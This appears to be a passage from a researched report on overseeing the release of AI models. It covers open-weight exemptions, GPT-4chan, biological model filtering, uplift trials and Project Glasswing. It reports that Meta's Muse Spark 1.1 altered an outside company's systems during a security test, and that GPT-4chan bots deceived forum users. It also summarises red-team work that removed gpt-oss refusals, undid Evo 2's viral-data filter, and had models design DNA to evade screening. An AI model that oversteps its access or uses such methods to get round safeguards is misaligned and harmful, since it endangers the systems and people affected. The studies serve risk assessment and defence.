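The order does not mention biology, and few academic groups could train a language model that hacks better than the leading commercial ones, so university models were never likely to qualify. Trump and colleagues, the academics who proposed the embargo window, welcome the order as a precedent but doubt that a voluntary, partly secret and purely American process would be enough for biological risks.

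On August 4 the White House described the details of its AI vetting plan to large AI companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, soon reported that open-weight models were exempt. Hess added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The most detailed account is *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which relays American reports based on unnamed sources. The review would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might face review later if they became much more capable.

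MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to exempting open-weight models from the review because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it any safer. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less. Defenders of the exemption often say that safeguards on an open model are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. A better reply is that the government's tests are supposed to measure what a model can do, which is most useful to know before an irreversible release.

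By December 2026 the government had not publicly confirmed or withdrawn the exemption. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. On November 24 a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington*. The quoted statement does not mention the review.

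The companies in a separate White House accord are taking on more oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on December 3. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee reviewing their compliance by the end of January 2027. No university took part. Congress may pass broader legislation after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that its form is unclear and that states may move faster.

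### GPT-4chan

The best-known case of a researcher publishing a contested model without prior review involved a language model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, who has a doctorate from ETH Zurich and makes YouTube videos about AI, released it in June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" message board, which is notorious for racism and other abuse. The model learned to write similar posts, and Kilcher then let bots use it to post on the same board without telling its users. By his account, the bots posted more than 30,000 messages. He also put the model's weights on the hosting site Hugging Face.

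Hugging Face first disabled the feature for trying the model on its website, then blocked downloads, but other people already had copies by then. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done, and several hundred people signed it. The signatories objected mainly to the deployment. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, for example to help detect it, but saw none for releasing bots on people who did not know about them. Kilcher called the project a prank and replied that his critics had not identified any actual harm.

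Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, said the experiment would never have passed a human research ethics board. She was probably right about the bots, since they deceived real people. But a board might not have considered the model itself, because the posts it was trained on were public and American boards are told to leave out long-range effects such as harm from later users. A university student could have trained the same model and posted its weights without needing anyone's approval.

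The case is weak evidence about oversight at universities, because Kilcher was working independently and no university had the authority to stop him. Liang and colleagues had proposed their review board the month before, but he would not have had to consult it. Only Hugging Face was able to act, and it did so after the release.

### Less computing power, peer review and openness

Academics can reply that they need less oversight than companies because they have far less computing power, other scientists review their papers, and they work in public, where anyone can check what they have done.

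The point about computing is strong for general-purpose language models, since a university can't afford to train a rival to the leading commercial systems. It is weaker for biology, where computing power may matter less. Small teams can also build on models that others paid to train. In Epoch's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of an existing model, including 58 based on the ESM-2 family of protein models.

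Peer review is a less convincing safeguard because reviewers mostly check whether the science is sound, and Hanke and colleagues say many biological models are released without peer review.

Openness makes academic work easier to study than much of what companies do. NTI (2026) observes that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, which design drugs with AI, give outsiders no access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also means policymakers know less about what the models can do. Epoch could carry out its survey only because so many teams publish their methods. However, this kind of scrutiny starts after publication, and nobody is obliged to do it.

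### The evidence that is missing

American and European law rarely requires anyone to examine a university's model for potential misuse before its release. In that sense, the claim that academic development lacks oversight is well founded. It is much harder to say how often someone examines a model when the law doesn't require it.

The most useful figure would be the share of high-risk models that had an outside review or a safeguard before release. Epoch has data on safeguards, which it leaves out of its public database but will share with researchers who have a legitimate interest. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have a catalogue of tools with risk ratings, but many of those tools are older than the models in Epoch's survey. To calculate the share, someone would need to rate the newer models and compare the ratings with Epoch's data. RAND is building an observatory that will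 rate new tools as they appear, which should make this easier.

Private reviews won't appear in published papers, so researchers would also have to ask the teams whether anyone outside the project had discussed misuse with them, and whether they had changed anything as a result. Funders could help by reporting how many proposals they have questioned. UK Research and Innovation, for example, could report how often its grant conditions on misuse have led to a change in a project.

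The same study should compare universities with companies that build similar biological tools. Universities are usually compared with the makers of leading language models, but those are large companies that also build a different kind of model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the institution from the effect of the model type. If companies with equally risky protein models take no more care than universities, a rule for academics alone would be hard to defend. If most high-risk university models have already had a serious outside review, new requirements would add little, even though 98.6% of biological models have no documented safeguard.

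## Whether tests before release can measure the risk

A testing requirement is useful only if the tests measure the danger. Evaluators can test the developer's model on the day of release, but if its weights are open, other people can start retraining it the next day. Even if evaluators could foresee every alteration, they would only have scores on a set of tasks, and a high score may not mean that anyone could cause harm with the model.

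Some of the best evidence on changes made to models after release comes from biology, where developers have left viral data out of a model's training and then published the weights.

### What leaving out viral data achieved

The precaution made Evo 2 worse at tasks involving viruses, as it did with ESM3. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, which seemed to confirm that it had learned little about these viruses.

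Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined how long this gap would last if someone retrained the model. They first measured Evo 2's perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next letter of a sequence. They retrained the model on a group of related viruses, leaving out one species, then tested it on that species. After 0.72 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. The result was the same for a second group of viruses.

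The gap lasted much longer when they left out a whole genus, the next grouping above species. In one virus family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by only about 20% after 1,000 training steps, although 50 steps had been enough for a missing species. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Proposals such as the Biosecurity Data Levels would therefore achieve little by restricting data on one dangerous species if data on its close relatives stayed public.

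Predicting what a mutation will do is a more worrying ability than predicting a sequence. To test it, Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2's rankings of mutated viruses with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Evo 2 averaged 0.034 as released and 0.164 after 28.9 hours of retraining on an H100 GPU. The retrained model's score was close to that of ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

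The filter had therefore lost most of its effect, but the ability that came back was weak. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues call it modest and do not think people could readily use the model to cause harm. ESM 2's similar score suggests that unfiltered models were not very good at this task either, so the filter had little to remove. The experiment can't show whether a filter would be as easy to undo in a model that started out much better at the task.

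Wei and colleagues also found that the released Evo 2 model already had some of the missing ability, though its outputs didn't show it. They recovered it without retraining, by analysing the model's internal calculations. The analysis predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the retrained model did. It also predicted how deadly different influenza strains were to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. That figure overstates what Evo 2 had learned about viruses, because the same analysis of Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, gave roughly 0.26. Still, an evaluator who looked only at Evo 2's outputs would have missed both abilities.

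Chan and colleagues describe a separate study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The results may not apply to other models or viruses, because both studies used the same family of models and Wei and colleagues had data on deadliness only for influenza A.

### Why filtering worked better in a language model

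O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering was much harder to undo. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, leaving documents on dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. Software flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list, and in some versions a small AI model then checked part of the flagged material for false alarms. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

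The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The result may differ from Evo 2's because much of what a language model needs to know about dangerous biology consists of separate facts that it can't work out from other text. Evo 2 had already learned many of the patterns in viral sequences from the DNA of other organisms. But the two studies measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly.

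The language models had a different weakness, because they could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. No safeguard in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered 50% of the questions on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get 25%. Developers would have to keep far more knowledge out of a leading model, which would also be better at using whatever someone gives it.

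Less thorough filtering may do very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for its open-weight language model gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. It found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose data it had not cut in the same way.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make and tested that version, rather than relying on the filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Developers of other open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can train a model to stop refusing.

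OpenAI's researchers played the role of a hypothetical team of skilled attackers that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing. This team could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. The researchers reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

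The difference was greatest on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. The retrained model scored higher than OpenAI's 20% estimate for human experts, which testing only the released model would not have revealed.

OpenAI then compared the retrained versions with other models. The comparison with its closed model o3 was important because the company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the research group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did no better than o3 on any hacking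 test, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before publishing the weights on August 5, 2025. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High threshold in biology or hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it that far. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI decided it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss.

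OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with rivals' open models that it had not retrained, which gave gpt-oss an advantage and probably made the added risk look larger than it was. But the test could also have understated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out. The result also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and the company had an interest in its own model passing.

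Test results can also become outdated. OpenAI used the best training methods it had in 2025, but people will still have the weights when better methods exist. Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider the total risk, since small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

A test like this costs far more than most universities could pay. But Wei and colleagues needed only about 29 hours on one type of chip to undo most of the effect of Evo 2's filter on its mutation predictions. Testing a retrained version should be affordable for many academic biological models, and there is little excuse for testing only the original.

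Even thorough tests may miss some dangers. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can prove a system dangerous but not safe. That month Anthropic admitted that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that demanded proof of safety would block almost every capable model. A workable rule has to specify how thoroughly evaluators must search for a danger before the developer can release the model if they don't find one.

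### Where models outscore experts

In these tests, a dangerous model is one that scores highly, and recent models already do. Chan and colleagues report that the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory problems, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own specialities.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) went beyond question-and-answer tests by giving eight language models software tools and three practical tasks in molecular biology. They ran each task ten times and paid biologists to do the same work for comparison. The biologists had doctorates or equivalent experience, had programmed for at least two years, and could spend up to five hours on each task. The scores include partial credit and exclude attempts that a model refused.

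| Task | Experts' average | Range of the models' averages | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that will join correctly | 33% | 70% to 100% | Three models refused more than half of the attempts |
| Design fragments that DNA-order screening would miss | 22% | 39% to 78% | Three models refused every attempt, and a fourth refused over 90% |
| Program a laboratory robot to join DNA | 20% | 51% to 100% | Only one model refused any attempts |

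The gap between models and experts is probably smaller than it looks. Only 9 to 13 experts completed each task, and they had to write code for work that biologists often do with ready-made design software. Some lost points for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues say a fairer comparison would let people use their normal tools.

The refusals are also a poor guide to what open models could do, since people can train a model with published weights to stop refusing. The two open-weight models in the study, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused anyway, and both scored at least twice the experts' average on the screening task.

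Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program for a robot to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person set up the equipment, told the model what each container held, and passed on error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the correct DNA.

### What happened when novices used the models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on whether such scores carry over to ordinary people, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

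For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their tasks covered the main skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

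The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. They pooled the results and estimated that AI made someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main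 result.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. That error matters to people who set safety thresholds by asking experts to imagine how much a model would help.

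### Why the scores and the trial diverge

DNA assembly gives the clearest comparison, because o4-mini, which had successfully directed the robot in Liu and colleagues' laboratory, was also among the models available to the novices. But completing the DNA assembly task was the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

In the robot experiment, someone had already chosen the kit and the DNA, and the robot moved the liquids. The novices, by contrast, had to choose materials from a long inventory that included irrelevant ones, and then do the work by hand. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner, but its orders were correct about as often as the other group's.

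An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Experts write most benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or whether to believe the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference explains part of the gap. They also think many participants could have used the models better. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

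Written advice also can't easily teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. AI may help much more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. The researchers warn against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results.

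The trial may understate what a determined attacker could do with AI. The participants could not study at home, they had only eight weeks, and much stronger models have come out since. Robots like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment could also replace some of the manual skill. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and make the whole process work.

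None of this settles how much a biological model such as Evo 2 would help a trained scientist. Work with harmless viruses suggests that skilled people can turn some digital designs into working organisms. Chan and colleagues report that scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, and that 16 of the resulting phages were viable. This result doesn't show how much the models added to what the scientists could have done without them.

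### Reviewers have to interpret the results

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is below that limit, but the plausible range includes 2. Hong and colleagues also point out that people have not agreed on how much help counts as meaningful. Better measurements would narrow the range, but people would still have to decide where to set the limit.

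The reviewers consulted about ESM3 agreed with one another, while those consulted about Twist Bioscience and Microsoft's DNA-screening study, which had confirmed that AI could alter proteins enough to get past some screening, did not. This contrast shows how much can depend on who is on the panel. James Diggans told the National Academies workshop that expert comments on such risks are essentially opinions.

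Because Twist and Microsoft set out to satisfy every reviewer, each one in effect had a veto. Under that rule, a larger panel is more likely to object to a release, even if the release is no more dangerous. If each reviewer had an independent 10% chance of objecting, a panel of three would raise at least one objection 27% of the time, and a panel of ten would do so 65% of the time.

EvolutionaryScale's instruction to focus on immediate risks may have helped its reviewers agree. But these are only two accounts, one about a paper on security flaws and the other about a model, so something else may explain the difference.

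A panel should therefore settle its time frame and voting rule before it sees a model. It would also help to separate how likely the model is to help someone cause harm from how much risk is acceptable, two judgements that reviewers tend to combine. Evidence can correct the first, but the second depends on values, and a funder or government may have a better claim to decide it than a panel of scientists. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to discuss hazardous information, so that reviewers could at least tell which of the two judgements they were arguing about.

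### Studies that would settle more of the question

To test data filtering, researchers need to train the same biological model several times, leaving out a different type of data each time. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of this kind. Researchers should then retrain each version and analyse its internal calculations, as Wei and colleagues did with Evo 2. This would show which omissions still limit the model after retraining, and whether filtering lasts better when the model would otherwise have been strong at the missing ability. The tests would have to cover more virus families and more models than the work so far.

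A larger laboratory trial could give a clearer answer about novices. If 6.6% of people complete the core tasks with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using a conventional two-sided test. That is roughly four times the size of Hong and colleagues' groups. Researchers could use fewer people if they allowed more time or chose tasks that more novices can finish. They should also recruit people with different levels of training and report the results for each level separately, as Chan and colleagues recommend. For open-weight models, the most useful addition would be a group using a model that researchers had already retrained for the task.

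To learn whether test scores predict what people achieve with a model, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with several models that have very different scores. Developers could use the cheap tests with more confidence if people did better with the higher-scoring models. Otherwise, a threshold based on those tests would restrict the wrong models.

Reviewers are much easier to study. Researchers could send the same model descriptions and test results to several independent panels, and vary the panels' instructions, voting rule and size. The amount of disagreement would show how far a developer can rely on any one panel.

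The most direct way to check worst-case testing would be to retest models that are already public. SecureBio still has the tests it ran on gpt-oss and could run them each year on the most capable altered version anyone has produced. If the scores stay close to OpenAI's 2025 estimate, other developers can trust this kind of test more. If the scores rise well above it, the difference would show how large a safety margin developers should leave before publishing weights.

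## Whether restricting release prevents more harm than it causes

A developer can learn from a good test how dangerous a model is, but not whether withholding it would help. The same release can help both people who want to misuse the model and people who want to stop them. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, and it may achieve little if another group is about to publish something similar.

### When publication helps attackers more

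In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analysed whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote the paper at Oxford during the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI had taken the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and critics used the same field's arguments for openness, that attackers will find out anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it.

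An attacker gains little from a publication if they could have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from other attackers, or if they can't understand it or lack the resources to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it. This zone differs for each part of a release. A new idea mostly helps strong researchers, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

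Defenders also gain less if they already had the knowledge or can't use it. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a defence once they hear of the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws rate well on these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it usually removes the flaw completely. Computers can then install it automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV. A country that learns how to enrich uranium is no better able to survive a nuclear attack.

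They expected AI to resemble software less than AI researchers assumed, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software might detect fake voices, but telephone companies would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector. Defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which could probably have made the published discoveries themselves.

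Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They had no data on how large that fraction was. They also did not consider how openness benefits science and the economy, so research that slightly harms security could still be worth publishing.

They rejected the popular argument for publishing that another group will soon release the same thing. If every team reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so they wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for setting a norm, but a team considering a delay still needs to know how much time the delay would gain.

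### What a delay is worth

A delay reduces harm only if defenders use it before someone else builds the same capability, as Trump and colleagues note about their embargo window.

Suppose a university team builds a model that finds flaws in the software of hospital infusion pumps. With access to the model, pump makers need three months to write patches, and hospitals need another four to install them. Attackers can use the model as soon as anyone publishes it or an equivalent.

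| What the team does | When a rival publishes an equivalent | When the repairs are finished | How long hospitals are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Makes no difference | Month 7 | 7 months |
| Gives the model only to pump makers | Month 10 | Month 7 | Not at all |
| Gives the model only to pump makers | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| Gives the model to nobody | Month 4 | Month 11 | 7 months |

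Hospitals are exposed from the time attackers first get access until the repairs are finished. If the team gives the model to nobody, the pump makers can't start repairs until the rival publishes, so hospitals are exposed later but for as long as if the team had published at once.

Supporters of open release could object that publication would bring in more people to help with repairs. If that cut the repair time from seven months to three, publishing at once would leave hospitals exposed for three months, the same as under restricted release if a rival appears at month 4. This depends on whether outsiders can speed up repairs, since they might write patches faster but can't install them in a hospital.

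If a rival publishes at month 4, restricting release prevents four months of exposure but also limits use of the model to the pump makers during that time. The team should publish at once if a month of exposure causes $200,000 of expected harm and a month of wider use is worth $300,000, and wait if those figures are reversed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For leading language models, the rival's arrival time roughly corresponds to how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. They used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations with resampled test scores.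 When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also couldn't include closed models that companies had kept to themselves.

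In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability alone. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, which had made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen.

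Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August, and several groups tested how close it came to the leading models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that its own caution was justified. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The same article reports an estimate of the lag by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is shorter than the one Barry found using Epoch's index of hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The browser maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open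 models, made a more general estimate from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
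| NIST, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Other tests gave mixed results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese open model matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and the company that ran the test used its own software.

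A defender with early access to a leading closed model should therefore plan on a head start of months rather than years. Attackers may need somewhat longer to use an open equivalent, because the strongest open models are too big for most people to run. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it. An attacker without the hardware could rent it or use a smaller, weaker model.

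None of these figures measures how soon someone would copy a university's biological model. That could take a few weeks if the code and data are public, or years if the model depends on laboratory measurements that nobody else has.

### How Project Glasswing used its time

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, so that selected defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, this was a favourable case for delay, because the danger was to software, which people can patch.

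Within about two months, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six independent firms checked 1,752 of the high or critical ones and confirmed more than 90%. One was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website, but wolfSSL's developers have fixed it.

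Some partners used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla employs its own programmers and can send updates directly to users, but many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers. Some of these maintainers reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down.

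Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the repairs through Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 fixes from 26,153 findings in September. By November 2 there were 217 fixes and 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an increase of 15 fixes and almost 12,000 findings in about two months.

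Thus about 0.6% of all findings had a recorded fix, but this figure understates the repair work. Anthropic had entered only 7,349 findings in the ledger, most of them since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 5,276 remained after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, and about 4% of those had a fix. The ledger also can't include every repair by Glasswing's partners, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the ledger records as fixed. Even so, 15 new fixes in two months is very few.

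Part of the delay occurred before maintainers heard about a flaw. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, so they had to do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

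Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they send the update to users. This delay used to be fairly safe because writing an attack took skill and effort. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Defenders now have to shorten the delay as well as write the fix.

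Glasswing therefore gave some defenders a useful head start, most clearly at Mozilla. Judging by the records, GLM-5.3 seems to have come out before flaws were fixed in much of the open-source software that Glasswing scanned. The delay would have achieved more if Anthropic had arranged more help for maintainers at the start, because dealing with flaws now took longer than finding them.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

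In biology, the best example of a well-used delay involves the DNA screening paper on which Twist Bioscience and Microsoft sought advice. It appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues.

Wittmann and colleagues waited to publish their finding that AI-altered proteins could get past some screening software. They first worked with its makers, who updated and retested it. The updated software caught many more of the altered designs, though not all. The published paper describes the problem and the fix openly, but scientists must apply for access to the sensitive details.

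This delay had several advantages over Glasswing's. Only a few software makers needed to be told, and they took part in the work. One update to a program could protect every company that used it. Trump and colleagues conclude that early warning helps when defenders also have a way to test their repairs.

The repair can't protect a DNA company that doesn't screen its orders, so some biosecurity researchers want a common global standard for screening. The repair was also a change to software. If a model had instead revealed how to make a virus spread more easily, defenders might have needed a new vaccine, and developing one could take much longer than any rival needs to catch up.

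### What restriction costs

Restricting release also reduces outside scrutiny, as Glasswing shows. Only 19% of Anthropic's findings were public by November, so Garrity could not check the rest. Anthropic said its rate of correct findings had risen from 90.8% to 94.2%, but he questioned how it had counted duplicates and withdrawn reports. Some of this secrecy is ordinary, since security researchers usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until there is a patch. But the secrecy also means the public has to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of whether withholding the model was worthwhile. Trump and colleagues favour such pauses but warn that a pause can become a "moat" for the developer or a "liability shield".

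Restricting release also makes it harder to do studies that need a model's weights, including some of AISI's own safety research. A government institute can ask a company for special access, but a doctoral student usually has much less influence.

For vaccine and virus research, the measured harms come from leaving viral data out of training, which restricts what a model can do rather than who can use it. The drop in Evo 2's performance looks modest, but the studies measured predictions, not delays in vaccine development.

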